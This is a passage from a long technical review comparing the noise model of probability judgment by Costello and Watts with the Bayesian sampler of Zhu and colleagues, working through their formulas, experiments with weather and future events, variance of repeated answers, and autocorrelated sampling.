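The table comes from their second experiment, with the Dublin students described earlier. They recruited 68 and excluded two for answering 100 or 0 to nearly every question. The other 66 judged nine pairs, each combining "cold", "rainy" or "icy" with "windy", "cloudy" or "sunny". They also answered the "and not" questions, which Z2 to Z8 require. The averages are close to zero for Z1 and Z2, 25 for Z3 to Z6, and 50 for Z7 and Z8, as the model predicts if d is about 0.25.

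The eight identities amount to fewer than eight successful predictions, because they all use the same six answers and simple algebra connects them. For example, Z4 = Z1 + Z5, Z8 = Z5 + Z6, and Z7 = Z1 + Z5 + Z6. Once Z1 is near zero and Z5 and Z6 are both near 25, the other five averages have to come out about where they did. So the findings that test the model are that Z1 is near zero and that Z5 and Z6 are about equal. The overlap also helps to explain why the estimates of d that Costello and Watts calculated for each student from six of the identities agreed so well (an average correlation of 0.79).

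Two of the published averages are also probably wrong, because they don't fit the algebra. Z3 must equal Z1 + Z6, which is 22.3, but the published value is 25.4. Z2 must equal Z6 − Z5, which is −0.3, but the published value is 3.8. The other averages are consistent to within a tenth of a point. The correction slightly affects one of the paper's main results. Costello and Watts pooled Z1 and Z2 and reported a combined average of −0.01. With the corrected Z2 it would be about −2, which is still small next to 25.

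They regard the cancellation in Z1 as their main evidence against the view that people judge probability by heuristics, or rules of thumb. If each of the four answers came from a heuristic with its own bias, there would be no reason for the biases to cancel. This is a reasonable argument against heuristics whose errors differ from question to question, but it is weaker against any process that shifts all answers towards the middle in the same way. Someone who answered 50% to every question would also get exactly zero on Z1, so the identities alone can't establish that the underlying beliefs are coherent.

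### How much misreading is plausible?

A misreading rate of 0.25 is high. People would misread a quarter of their memories when counting them, so their average answers could not fall below 25%, even for an event that never happens, or rise above 75%.

The spread of the answers can be used to estimate how many memories people use. In the 2014 version of the model, the woman goes through the same m days every time and only the misreadings vary, so the variance of an answer is d(1 − d)/m. With d = 0.25 and m = 100, Z1 should have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The observed figure is 28, which would require m to be about ten. In later papers, including *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* by Costello, Watts and Fisher, the person instead draws a random sample of memories and misreads some of them. Sampling adds scatter without changing the average answer, and the same calculation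 then gives a sample of roughly 10 to 13. Both estimates assume that the errors in the four answers are independent and that nothing else adds scatter, so the true number could be larger.

Later experiments tested the identities on other kinds of event. In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts collected results for ten pairs of weather events and six pairs of political or economic ones, such as "Britain has left the European Union" with "Greece has left the European Union". People can't remember future events, so the model has to assume that they imagine possible outcomes and count those. With probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, Z1 averaged 0.00 and 0.03 for two groups of weather pairs and −0.07 for the political and economic pairs. Christopher Fisher and Christopher Wolfe ran a separate study using 34 descriptions of people's personalities, in which Z1 averaged −0.03.

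Z5 and Z6 were again well above zero, averaging between 0.20 and 0.28 for the weather and about 0.4 for political and economic events. People plausibly make more errors about an unfamiliar future than about the weather. But with d = 0.4, every average answer must lie between 40% and 60%, so it is hard to tell someone who counts very badly from someone who has no idea and answers near the middle.

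Averages for single pairs of events were mostly within 0.08 of zero on Z1. The exception was "Europe has grown noticeably poorer" with "unemployment in Europe is above 20%", at −0.19. Twelve of the 16 averages were negative, which the original model doesn't explain. A later change to the model might. Costello, Watts and Fisher let people misread "and" and "or" events at a higher rate, d + Δd, on the grounds that a judgment about two things has more places to go wrong. Putting this into the formulas gives

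average of Z1 = 2Δd × [P(A) + P(B) − 1]

So Z1 should be negative when both events are improbable, positive when both are probable, and zero only when their probabilities add up to 1. If Δd is 0.1 and each event has a latent probability of 0.2, Z1 averages −0.12. The drawback of this change is that the 2014 model's most striking prediction, that Z1 is zero for every pair of events, becomes an approximation.

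### Judging whether a sample fits

People also reason in the other direction, starting with a probability and judging whether what they see agrees with it. Costello and Watts (2018) extended the model to these inferences in *Probability Theory Plus Noise* and found that noise can push the resulting judgments away from 0.5.

Suppose a woman has a record of the weather in an unknown town, in which 34% of the days are rainy, and wants to know which long-run rate of rain would best account for it. In the model, she picks a candidate rate, imagines many batches of days from a town with that rate, and checks how often an imagined batch has as many rainy days as the record. But she misreads some of the imagined days. With d = 0.1, a town where it rains on 30% of days looks to her like one where it rains on 34%, so 30% fits the record best. In general, if the record shows a proportion q, the best-fitting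 rate is

(q − d) / (1 − 2d)

This is the formula for the average answer run backwards. A record with 34% rainy days leads her to 30%, and a record with 66% leads her to 70%. (The formula only works for q between d and 1 − d. A record with 5% rainy days would give a negative rate.)

The extension also has to account for a classic experiment in which people's inferences are too cautious. Researchers show people two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% black and the other the reverse, pick a bag at random and draw chips from it. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favor of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each black chip divides them by 7/3. If 8 of 12 chips are red, the four extra reds give odds of about 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. People usually favor the mostly red bag but give it a lower probability.

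In the noise model, a person judges how likely each bag would be to produce the sample by imagining draws from both. Misreading some of those draws makes the bags seem more alike. With d = 0.1, the mostly red bag seems to be 66% red and the other 34%, and the judged probability is 0.93. With d = 0.25, they seem to be 60% and 40% red, and the judged probability is about 0.84. The same noise that exaggerates an estimate of a single rate therefore makes a judgment between two bags too cautious.

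### A task without the bias

Some experiments find no conservatism, which is a problem for a model in which noise always pulls estimates towards the middle. In 2014 the psychologist C. R. Gallistel and colleagues had people draw colored circles one at a time from a hidden box on a computer screen and use a slider to show what proportion of the box's circles they thought were one color. From time to time the computer swapped the box without telling them. After each draw, people could adjust the slider, leave it alone, or click a button to report that the box had changed. Their median estimates matched the true proportion across the whole range, and they typically noticed a change after about 12 draws.

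Costello and Watts argue that this task combines the two kinds of reasoning, so the two effects of noise cancel. Suppose that 90% of the circles in the box are green and d = 0.1. A person who counts the greens among her last few draws will get about 82% on average, but her counts will vary a lot. Whenever she moves the slider, she sets it to one of these counts. She then checks whether the setting still fits the circles she is seeing by imagining draws from a box with that proportion, and she misreads some of those draws too. An imagined box that is 90% green looks about 82% green to her, which matches her average count of the real draws. So settings near 90% pass the check most often and stay in place longest, although she doesn't choose them most often.

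In a simulation, 500 participants each saw 1,000 draws and kept between 5 and 20 recent ones in mind. Without noise, their median estimates matched the true proportions. Noise with d = 0.1 in the counting alone pulled the estimates towards 0.5, and noise in the checking alone pushed them away from it. With the same amount of noise in both, the estimates matched the true proportions again. The simulated participants with noise in both noticed changes after a median of 12 draws, as the real participants did, and their estimates had a root mean squared error of 0.17, within the real participants' range of 0.15 to 0.21.

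These simulations show that the noise model can be consistent with Gallistel's data, but they give little reason to prefer it. Simulated participants with no noise also matched the true proportions, noticed changes after a median of 10 draws and had an average error of 0.15. The cancellation also requires the same error rate in counting and checking, which Costello and Watts assume but didn't measure. A better test would have the same people track a hidden box and answer the weather questions. Under the noise model, someone with a high misreading rate should be strongly biased on the weather questions but not on the box.

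## What changes when a person draws a few samples and corrects them with a prior?

A woman who recalls four dry days and reports the raw frequency will say it never rains. By the same logic, someone who wins a coconut with his only throw should expect to win with every throw, and someone who has always lost the lottery should call winning impossible. Zhu and colleagues use the coconut and lottery examples to argue that people should moderate what a small sample suggests, and propose that they do. In the Bayesian sampler, a person reads every sample correctly and then pulls the frequency towards 50%, perhaps without being aware of it.

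Suppose the woman adds one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day to her four real ones. No rainy days out of four becomes one out of six, or 17%, and four out of four becomes 83%. With four draws, the typical error of these corrected answers (the root mean squared distance from p) is 17 points whatever p is. The typical error of the raw frequency is 25 points when p is 0.5, 20 points when p is 0.2 and 7 points when p is 0.02. So the correction helps when p is between about 0.13 and 0.87 and hurts outside that range. If every value of p is equally likely, adding the two imaginary days improves accuracy exactly as much as drawing two more real ones. This gain is large with four samples but negligible with 400.

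### Deriving the answer

The two imaginary days come from Bayes' rule. Before recalling anything, the woman gives each possible probability of rain t a weight proportional to

t^(β − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1)

The prior is the Beta(β, β) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. With β = 1, it gives all probabilities equal weight, an assumption that Thomas Bayes suggested and Laplace later adopted. Smaller values of β put more weight near 0 and 1.

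She then recalls N days, of which x are rainy. If the probability of rain is t, the chance of that result is proportional to t^x × (1 − t)^(N − x). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior weight, giving

t^(x + β − 1) × (1 − t)^(N − x + β − 1)

which is a Beta(x + β, N − x + β) distribution. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so if she reports the mean,

answer = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

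In effect she adds β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses. Since x averages Np over many repetitions,

average answer = Np / (N + 2β) + β / (N + 2β)

As β approaches zero, the answer approaches the raw frequency. Reporting raw frequencies therefore amounts to using a strange prior, in which every event is either certain or impossible.

### The same averages as the noise model

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8p + 0.1. The noise model with d = 0.1 gives the same line, so the sampler also reproduces all six of the man's weather answers. In general the two models have the same averages whenever

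d = β / (N + 2β)

The eight identities from Costello and Watts's experiments therefore can't distinguish the two models, and the 2014 results support a prior as much as they support misreading. The averages can't separate β from N either, because four samples with β = 0.5 produce the same line as eight with β = 1. Zhu and colleagues also let people draw fewer samples for "and" and "or" questions, which has the same effect on the averages as Costello and Watts's higher misreading rate for those questions.

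The match is limited because Zhu and colleagues restrict β to values between 0 and 1, so the equivalent d can't exceed 1/3, which it reaches with a single sample and β = 1. The model can't produce the average of about 0.4 on Z5 and Z6 for political and economic events unless people draw smaller samples for "and" questions or β is larger.

The models also differ on whether drawing more samples reduces the bias. Under the sampler, a person who draws more samples needs less correction, so her average answers move closer to p. Under the noise model they don't, because she misreads the same share of a larger sample. *Noise in Cognition* describes a later extension, the "autocorrelated Bayesian sampler", in which the number of samples also determines how long a person takes to respond. If that is right, people should give less moderate answers when they take longer over the same question.

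### Single answers

Two people can have the same average answer and give quite different individual answers. With N = 8 and β = 1, a person who corrects with the prior can only answer 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. In the noise model, a person who reads all eight samples as misses answers 0%.

Suppose a person draws eight samples to judge an event with p = 0.02, such as snow in a mild town. Her average answer is 11.6% under both the noise model with d = 0.1 and the sampler. Under the noise model, she says 0% about 37% of the time, and some much higher answers raise the average. Under the sampler, she says 10% about 85% of the time and never says less.

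People sometimes answer 0 or 100, which the sampler can't produce, but this doesn't refute the model. Someone who reasons that snow can't fall on a warm day doesn't need to sample, and a person with a very large sample could round a small answer down to zero. Rounding is a problem for both models. With one sample and β = 1, for example, the sampler allows only the answers 1/3 and 2/3, so a person who rounds these to 35% and 65% has technically given two answers the model rules out.

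### Conditional probabilities

The models predict different average answers when a question asks for a conditional probability. The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true, and it equals P(A and B) / P(B).

In the Bayesian sampler, the woman imagines only cases in which B is true and checks how many have A as well. Zhu and colleagues point out that it would be wasteful to imagine all sorts of throws at all sorts of coconuts and then discard those that don't fit the question. They assume that she draws as many samples as for a simple question, so the usual formula applies:

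average answer = N × P(A | B) / (N + 2β) + β / (N + 2β)

Costello and Watts's original model didn't cover these questions. Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, extended it by having the woman count the days that she reads as B and find the share of them that she also reads as A. She can now go wrong twice, because some of the days she counts as B aren't B, and she also misreads A. The average becomes

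average answer = [(1 − 2d)² P(A and B) + d(1 − 2d)(P(A) + P(B)) + d²] / [(1 − 2d) P(B) + d]

The denominator is the share of days that she reads as B, and the numerator is the share that she reads as both A and B. In the weather example, suppose the question is how likely a rainy day is to be cold. With d = 0.1, she reads 42 out of 100 days as rainy. Of the 30 days that are rainy and cold, she reads 24.3 as both (0.9 × 0.9 × 30). Misreadings add 0.9 from the rainy days that aren't cold, 1.8 from the cold days that aren't rainy and 0.4 from the rest. That makes 27.4 out of 42, or 65%. The latent probability is 75%, and the sampler's average is 70%.

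The gap between the models grows when both events are rare and usually occur together. In the lower half of the table, 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both (invented numbers again).

| Question | Latent probability | Noise model, d = 0.1 | Bayesian sampler, N = 8, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, if rainy | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Rainy, if cold | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Icy, if frosty | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
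| Icy, if not frosty | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The noise model gives only 0.43 because she reads 18 days in 100 as frosty, and half of those days are not frosty. The models agree when the two events are independent or when B is certain.

Multiplying the noise model's conditional answer by its answer for B cancels the denominator and leaves the share of days that she reads as both. The share is the same whichever event comes first, so Bayes' rule, P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A), holds on average despite the noise. The same cancellation protects the identity

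P(icy | frosty) P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) P(not frosty) − P(icy) = 0

Costello and Watts tested six identities of this kind on 60 Dublin students, who judged ten pairs of weather events between them. The averages were all within 0.02 of zero. This looks like strong support for the noise model, but the sampler predicts almost the same thing for most pairs. Its average for the icy and frosty identity is

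d(1 − 2d) × [P(icy | frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) − 2P(icy)]

where d stands for β/(N + 2β). The factor d(1 − 2d) is never more than 1/8, and the bracket is small for loosely related events. The same identity for "cold", split into rainy and dry days, comes to less than 0.01 in the weather example. For the icy and frosty days in the table it is 0.05.

### The 2020 experiments

Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of closely related events that were either both rare or both common. They chose "icy" and "frosty" as the rare pair and "normal" and "typical" as the common pair. The sampler predicts that four identities, including the one above, will be above zero for the rare pair and below zero for the common pair, while the noise model predicts zero for all of them. Fifty-nine people at the University of Warwick answered 20 questions about each pair, including conditional ones, and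 went through the whole set three times.

Seven of the eight averages differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The eighth, for one identity with "normal" and "typical", was close to zero. These results are the best evidence against the noise model's account of conditional probabilities, because the direction of the errors flips between the pairs, as the sampler predicts.

The other experiment, which they ran first, used 84 people and more loosely related events ("cold" with "rainy" and "windy" with "cloudy"). They dropped a third pair, "warm" and "snowy", from the analysis because it was too strongly related. The four identities came out near zero for both remaining pairs, which fits either model.

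Zhu and colleagues then fitted each model to each person's averaged answers. They gave every model three free latent probabilities for each pair of events, since nobody can observe these directly, and penalized models for extra parameters. The table shows for how many people each model fitted best.

| Answers included | Bayesian sampler | Noise model | Raw frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related events, all questions | 40 | 18 | 1 |
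| Closely related events, without "or" questions | 37 | 20 | 2 |
| Closely related events, without people who ever answered 0 or 100 | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| Loosely related events, all questions | 52 | 32 | 0 |

The researchers removed the "or" questions as a check because "icy or frosty" can sound like two names for the same thing. The sampler leads in every row, but its lead in the third row could be due to chance (p = 0.20). They repeated the check on the other experiment, but the published shares for that experiment add up to 115%, so at least one share must be wrong.

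Averaging hides differences between the individual answers that the models predict. Zhu and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of each person's raw answers with the spread each model predicts, measuring how far one histogram would have to shift to match the other. The better-fitting model depended on how many samples they allowed. With a limit of 17, the sampler fitted more people in both experiments. With a limit over 200, the two models tied for closely related events. For loosely related events, the noise model fitted more people once the limit reached 24.

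The formulas suggest why the noise model did better than the sampler with large samples. Someone who gives nearly the same answer every time must be drawing many samples. With 200 samples and β = 1, the sampler's correction is at most half a percentage point, so that person's answers should also be nearly coherent. Under the noise model, a person who misreads a tenth of 200 memories can be both consistent and biased. But people who round to the nearest 5 or 10 look more consistent than they are, so the noise model's success with large samples may partly be an artifact of rounding. The rough estimate of 10 to 13 samples from the 2014 data is in the range where the sampler did better, but that estimate assumes the noise model.

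Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, analyzed the same data with a method that allows for rounding and stray responses. The best-fitting model was a hybrid in which people misread samples, as Costello and Watts hold, but answer conditional questions by imagining only cases where the condition is true, as Zhu and colleagues hold. Zhu and colleagues had already noted that such a hybrid predicts the same average answers as their own model for every question.

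So the icy and frosty result shows how people handle the word "if", but not whether the moderation comes from error or from a prior, because both are compatible with either treatment of conditionals. Only the spread of individual answers can distinguish the two explanations, and so far that evidence is mixed.

### Is incoherence a price worth paying?

Zhu and colleagues claim that the sampler gives up coherence to gain accuracy. For a single question, the argument is sound, because the mean of the updated distribution has the smallest expected squared error of any answer, provided the prior is right. Zhu and colleagues also object to calling the moderation a bias. If it never rains in some town, a visitor who puts the chance of rain at 10% after eight dry days is too high, but eight dry days can't rule out rain.

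Misreading samples shifts the average estimate in the same way as correcting with a prior, but it adds scatter and makes estimates less accurate. With eight samples and all values of p equally likely, the typical error is 13 points with the correction, 14 points for raw frequencies, and 17 points for someone who misreads a tenth of her samples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that evolution may have tolerated noisy recall because it makes estimates more accurate, but that would only work if something else averaged out the scatter.

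The correction also has to be about the right size. Zhu and colleagues simulated worlds with different mixes of probabilities and found that a β = 1 prior helps with one to four samples, if the prior is close to the true mix, and matters little by ten. They also estimated the mix from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance", and the best fit was β = 0.27, with many events near 0 or 1. If that is the mix people face, the β = 1 correction is worse than no correction for any sample of two or more. A prior with β = 0.27 would still help, but it is too weak to produce the average of about 0.25 that the Dublin students showed on Z5 and Z6. If a person draws the same number of samples for every question, that average would require about half a sample per question. The frequency of such phrases is a rough guide to the events people have to judge, so this result casts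 doubt on the optimality claim but doesn't refute it.

The incoherence comes from applying the same prior separately to each question. Before recalling anything, the woman would answer 50% for each of "rainy and cold", "rainy and not cold" and "rainy". The first two should add up to the third, so no consistent set of beliefs about the weather could include all three priors. Drawing samples reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it.

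A different prior avoids the problem. She could add half an imaginary day to each of the four kinds of day, instead of one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each question, and answer every question from the same total. "Rainy" then gets two halves because it covers two kinds of day, and "rainy and cold" gets one half. With eight samples, the averages are as follows.

| Event | Latent probability | Separate prior for each question | One prior over four kinds of day |
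|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rainy and cold | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Rainy and not cold | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Cold and not rainy | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Rainy or cold (or both) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The right-hand column is just as hedged but perfectly coherent, and it is no harder to calculate. A small sample therefore doesn't force anyone to be incoherent on average. But people's answers don't look like that column, which would make every identity average zero.

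Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they offer two defenses of the separate prior. One is that someone who draws fresh samples for each question would give incoherent answers anyway, so losing coherence on average does little harm. We can check this with the trader from the first section. Suppose the woman draws eight fresh samples per question, and the trader sees her three prices for rainy days before deciding which bets to buy and which to sell. The defense holds in this case, since the trader makes about 20 cents per round if the woman reports raw frequencies and about 18 cents if she corrects them, because the corrected prices vary less. But the defense fails if the trader knows about the bias and has to choose her side before seeing the prices. She then makes nothing on average from raw frequencies and 10 cents from corrected ones.

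Their other defense is that real questions are ambiguous. Success at the coconut shy could mean knocking the coconut off, or knocking it off without breaking it. The second reading is a conjunction, which the coherent prior would treat differently, so using one prior for everything may be simpler and safer. They acknowledge that this is a guess, and it doesn't fit their experiments especially well. Participants who read the words "icy and not frosty" could have had little doubt that they were judging a conjunction. They might still have applied a habit that serves them better elsewhere, but nobody has yet shown that people drop the habit when a question's structure is obvious and accuracy matters.

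## What do repeated answers to the same question show about the sampling?

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict the same average answers to most questions, but they differ on how much a person's answers should vary around the average. Suppose a woman answers one question many times and her answers average E. If she misreads some of her samples, each draw goes into her count with probability E. Her answer is the share of N such draws, so the variance formula for a raw frequency holds with E in place of p:

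variance = E(1 − E) / N

The predicted spread of a person's repeated answers, plotted against their average answer, forms an arch that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Someone who misreads more gives averages closer to 50%, but the points lie on the same arch because the formula doesn't include the misreading rate.

In the Bayesian sampler, she counts x hits, which have variance Np(1 − p), and reports (x + β)/(N + 2β). Adding β leaves the variance alone, and dividing by N + 2β divides it by the square of that number:

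variance = Np(1 − p) / (N + 2β)²

Rewriting p in terms of E gives

variance = E(1 − E)/N − β(N + β) / [N(N + 2β)²]

The second term is the same for every event, so the prior lowers the whole arch by that amount. In the weather example, rain has a latent probability of 0.4, and with N = 8 both a misreader with d = 0.1 and a sampler with β = 1 average 42%. The misreader's variance is 0.42 × 0.58/8 = 0.0305. The sampler's is 0.0113 lower, or 0.0192, matching the direct formula (8 × 0.24/100). The standard deviations are about 17 percentage points for the misreader and 14 for the sampler.

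The lowered arch reaches zero before the ends of the scale because, for an event that never happens, the sampler counts no hits and answers 10% every time.

The 2014 version of the noise model predicts no arch at all, because its variance, d(1 − d)/m, is the same for every event.

### Asking three times

In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues turned these formulas into a test that doesn't require knowing p. For each person and question, they took the mean E and the variance of three answers, then fitted a line to the variance as a function of E(1 − E). The slope estimates 1/N. The intercept should be zero if people only misread samples and negative if they apply a prior after counting.

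The data came from the two experiments that Zhu and colleagues published in 2020 and two new ones, one on weather and one on future events such as Joe Biden winning a second term. Participants, mostly students at the University of Warwick, answered three blocks of 40 or 60 questions, each in random order, in 30 to 40 minutes.

| Events | People | Slope | Intercept | Sample size N | Prior strength β | Average answer where the variance reaches zero |
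|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy and frosty; normal and typical | 59 | 0.372 | −0.026 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 8% |
| Cold and rainy; windy and cloudy; warm and snowy | 84 | 0.150 | −0.007 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 5% |
| Snowy and stormy; thundery and humid; mild and foggy | 69 | 0.324 | −0.024 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 8% |
| Future events | 111 | 0.156 | −0.006 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 4% |

The arch appears in all four experiments, as it does in language models' repeated answers, and all four intercepts are reliably below zero. The line lets us estimate N and β separately, which averages alone do not. In the first row, the slope is 0.372, so N = 1/0.372, or 2.7. Dividing the size of the intercept by the slope gives d(1 − d) = 0.070, so d = 0.076. The formula d = β/(N + 2β) then gives β = 0.24.

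These samples are much smaller than the medians of 10 and 48 estimated in 2020 by comparing histograms of the same data. To test the two methods, Sundh and colleagues simulated 100 people with known sample sizes. Comparing histograms overestimated N by 20 on average, while fitting a line overestimated it by less than one. They also simulated 100 experiments without a prior, and none produced a significant intercept, so the fitting method doesn't create one.

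Only 21 of 59 participants in the first experiment and 4 of 84 in the second had a significant negative intercept. The simulations suggest that three answers per question are often too few to detect one person's prior.

The estimated priors are close to the β = 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues derived from everyday probability phrases, and that prior was too weak to produce the Dublin students' average of about 0.25 on Z5 and Z6. Drawing fewer samples for "and" questions raises the predicted average, but even with a single sample per "and" question, the first row's values and P(A) = 0.4 give a Z5 average of only about 0.18.

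Misreading could account for the rest, since it wouldn't show up in the line. Sundh and colleagues think misreading adds little, because earlier work usually put d at about 0.1 in total. But a person with the first row's prior would also have to misread about a fifth of her samples to reach a d of 0.25. The comparison is rough because the Dublin and Warwick students answered different questions.

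The sampler also predicts that people who draw more samples (larger N) are less biased (smaller d). Across individuals, estimates of N and d correlated at between −0.39 and −0.54. But both estimates come from the same fitted line, so an error in the line affects both. A stronger test would estimate N from the spread of a person's answers and the bias from that person's averages on the identities.

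The arch can also peak below 50%. Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*, asked people to judge the probabilities of dice rolls in five experiments. The answers leaned towards low values and varied most below 50%. Misreading can't explain the low peak, even if people misread hits and misses at different rates, because the variance is then E(1 − E)/N, which always peaks at 50%. A prior with more imaginary misses than hits can explain it, because it moves the peak below 50%. For example, with three samples, half an imaginary hit and one and a half imaginary misses, the peak is at 40%.

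### Samples that resemble one another

All of these formulas assume independent draws. To draw independently, the mind would need some access to the probability of every possibility, but sampling is supposed to avoid calculating all those probabilities. People's successive thoughts also tend to be related. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) therefore built a model in which each sample depends on the one before.

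In their main example, a screen briefly shows 24 dots and a person has to say whether there were more than 25. Suppose she has 23 in mind. She considers a nearby number, such as 25, and moves to it if it seems more plausible given what she saw. If it seems less plausible, then in the simplest algorithm of this kind she moves with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of 23, and otherwise stays at 23. She only has to compare two numbers at a time. In the long run she visits each number in proportion to its probability, but her successive samples are close together.

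The model uses an algorithm called MC³, which runs several such chains at once. One chain supplies the samples while the others explore more widely. When one of the others finds another plausible region, it can swap places with the sampling chain. This helps when memories are clustered, as the teacher's thoughts about schools and about bloated government seemed to be.

In the model, a person making a choice stops sampling when one option leads by a set number of samples. Her confidence is the winning option's share of the samples, adjusted by a prior. With a prior of β = 1 and a required lead of two, she is 75% confident if the first two samples agree, but only 51% confident if she stops after 100 samples, at 51 to 49. This matches the finding that people are more confident in decisions they reach quickly. If an experimenter asks her to be accurate, she waits for a larger lead, which makes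 her slower and more confident, as experiments also show.

The model also accounts for when mistakes are slow and when they are fast. Because neighboring samples are alike, some trials have a long run of mixed evidence, and those trials take longer and go wrong more often. In easy tasks done at speed, most mistakes come from the prior, which favors whichever option was right on the previous trial. When that option is now wrong, it starts with an advantage and can be chosen quickly.

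Comparing the number of dots with 25.5 before estimating it pushed people's estimates away from 25.5, while comparing it with 75.5 pulled them towards 75.5. The model explains the pull by starting the chain at the far value, 75.5. It explains the push away from the near value, 25.5, by stopping sampling only once the samples lean to one side of that value.

The paper lists 22 such effects and reports that the full model accounts for all of them, while each simplified version misses some. The evidence is mostly that simulations with one set of parameters produce effects in the right direction. For two of the 22, which depend on whether a question mentions typical or unusual examples, the paper gives an argument but no simulation. In *Quantitatively fitting the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler to accuracy and response time data*, Li, Castillo and colleagues have since taken on the harder task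 of matching exact numbers.

For probability questions, the 2023 model assumes that people draw a fixed number of samples, so slower answers need not be more extreme. In three experiments, average response times were about the same across the probability scale, which fits this assumption.

Correlation between samples changes how to read the table of Sundh and colleagues' results. Suppose a person draws eight samples, neighboring ones correlate at 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. Her answers then vary as much as if she had drawn about three independent samples, so the line would give N = 3.2. The estimate of d would still be correct, but the estimate of the prior, β, depends on N and would be too low by a factor of 2.5, so a true β of 0.75 would appear as 0.3. The estimates of three to seven samples are therefore better read as minimums, and their match with everyday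 probability phrases may be a coincidence.

### Answers that wander

If each answer starts where the last one ended, answers should depend on one another too. Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise* (2022) by asking people to reproduce a time interval. Participants listened for a minute to beeps spaced a third of a second, one second or three seconds apart, then pressed a key at that rate up to 1,030 times. Thirty people produced enough presses to analyze.

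The researchers broke each series of intervals into fast and slow fluctuations. If the power of the fluctuations at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^α, then α = 0 means independent answers and α = 2 means a random walk, in which each answer is the previous one plus a random step. Fluctuations with α from 0.5 to 1.5 are called 1/f noise, and they mean that an answer still resembles answers from long before. Twenty-one of the 30 people fell in that range. The changes between successive intervals were mostly small with occasional large jumps, clearly so for 23 people. In a second task, ten people typed animal names as they came to mind. The pauses between names showed 1/f noise for nine of them and were occasionally long for all ten.

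This kind of noise averages out slowly. Averaging 100 independent answers cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 10. With α = 0.5, the factor is only about 3, and with α of 1 or more, the average never settles as long as the pattern continues. The mean α in the key-pressing task was 1.27.

But a series of answers can wander even when the underlying belief stays fixed. The researchers fitted MC³ to each person's series, with a fixed bell curve as the distribution it sampled from, and it produced 1/f noise for 18 of the 21 people who had shown it. MC³ fitted best for 28 of the 30 participants, though in the animal task the simpler one-chain algorithm fitted best for seven of the ten. However, participants never heard the beeps again after the first minute, so their memory of the target may also have drifted. The task also required pressing a key a thousand times in a row, which is unlike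 judging "icy and frosty" three times with dozens of other questions in between.

### Rounding, memory and the ends of the scale

The most obvious alternative to sampling as an explanation for why answers vary less near 0% and 100% is that the scale ends there. Sundh and colleagues simulated people who add normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 10 points, to a fixed answer, and cut off anything outside the scale. The slopes were between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.15 to 0.37 in the experiments, and the intercepts were positive. Intercepts became negative only with noise above 30 points, so the bounds alone are an unlikely explanation.

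Noise added to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is harder to dismiss. A given change in log-odds moves a probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. The resulting variance is roughly proportional to the square of p(1 − p), which flattens the arch near its ends, and a straight line fitted to variance against p(1 − p) has a negative intercept. Sundh and colleagues acknowledge that models with this noise can match the intercepts they found if its standard deviation is above about 0.8. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because it predicts a negative intercept whatever its parameters. That is a fair reason, but noise of 0.8 is not extreme. For an event at 50%, it gives a standard deviation of a little under 20 percentage points, about what the fitted lines for the second and fourth experiments give.

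Sundh and colleagues did not test for rounding, but its direct effect seems small. A person with three samples and no prior can answer 0, 33, 67 or 100. Rounding these answers to the nearest 10 gives an intercept of about −0.005, and rounding to the nearest 5 gives about +0.003. The intercept in the experiments was roughly −0.025 for samples of that size. A habit of giving favorite numbers is a bigger concern. Someone who types 5 whenever an event seems very unlikely has zero variance at an average of 5%, just as the prior predicts. *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, which did allow for rounding and stray responses, favored misreading over a prior on the data from the first two experiments. The negative intercept is therefore weaker evidence for a prior than its p-values suggest.

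Participants may also have remembered their earlier answers. The random order and the long blocks made this harder, but nobody measured how often it happened. If a person repeats her previous answer from memory half the time, the variance of her three answers falls by about 40% for every event. The intercept would stay at zero without a prior, but the estimate of N from the line would be too high. If she remembers extreme answers better than middling ones, the intercept would also become negative.

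One of the paper's numbers suggests that people may have remembered their earlier answers. Sundh and colleagues report a median standard deviation of at most 10 points in all the experiments, but the fitted line for the first experiment gives 26 points at an average of 50% and 18 points at 20%. If the median is over questions, three independent samples per answer could produce such a low median only if about half of the questions had averages below 14% or above 86%, which seems unlikely for that set. More plausibly, people often gave nearly the same answer again and occasionally gave a very different one.

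People clearly pass the first half of the scatter test, because their answers change when nothing relevant has changed, and they change most in the middle of the scale, as sampling predicts. Sundh and colleagues assume the other half, that the answers scatter around a stable value. This is reasonable for three answers given within 40 minutes with no new information. Comparing people's average answers in the first and third blocks would reveal a steady drift, but it would take many more than three answers per question to distinguish a slow wander in the answers from a change in the belief.

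## Can noise explain why people rate a conjunction above one of its parts?

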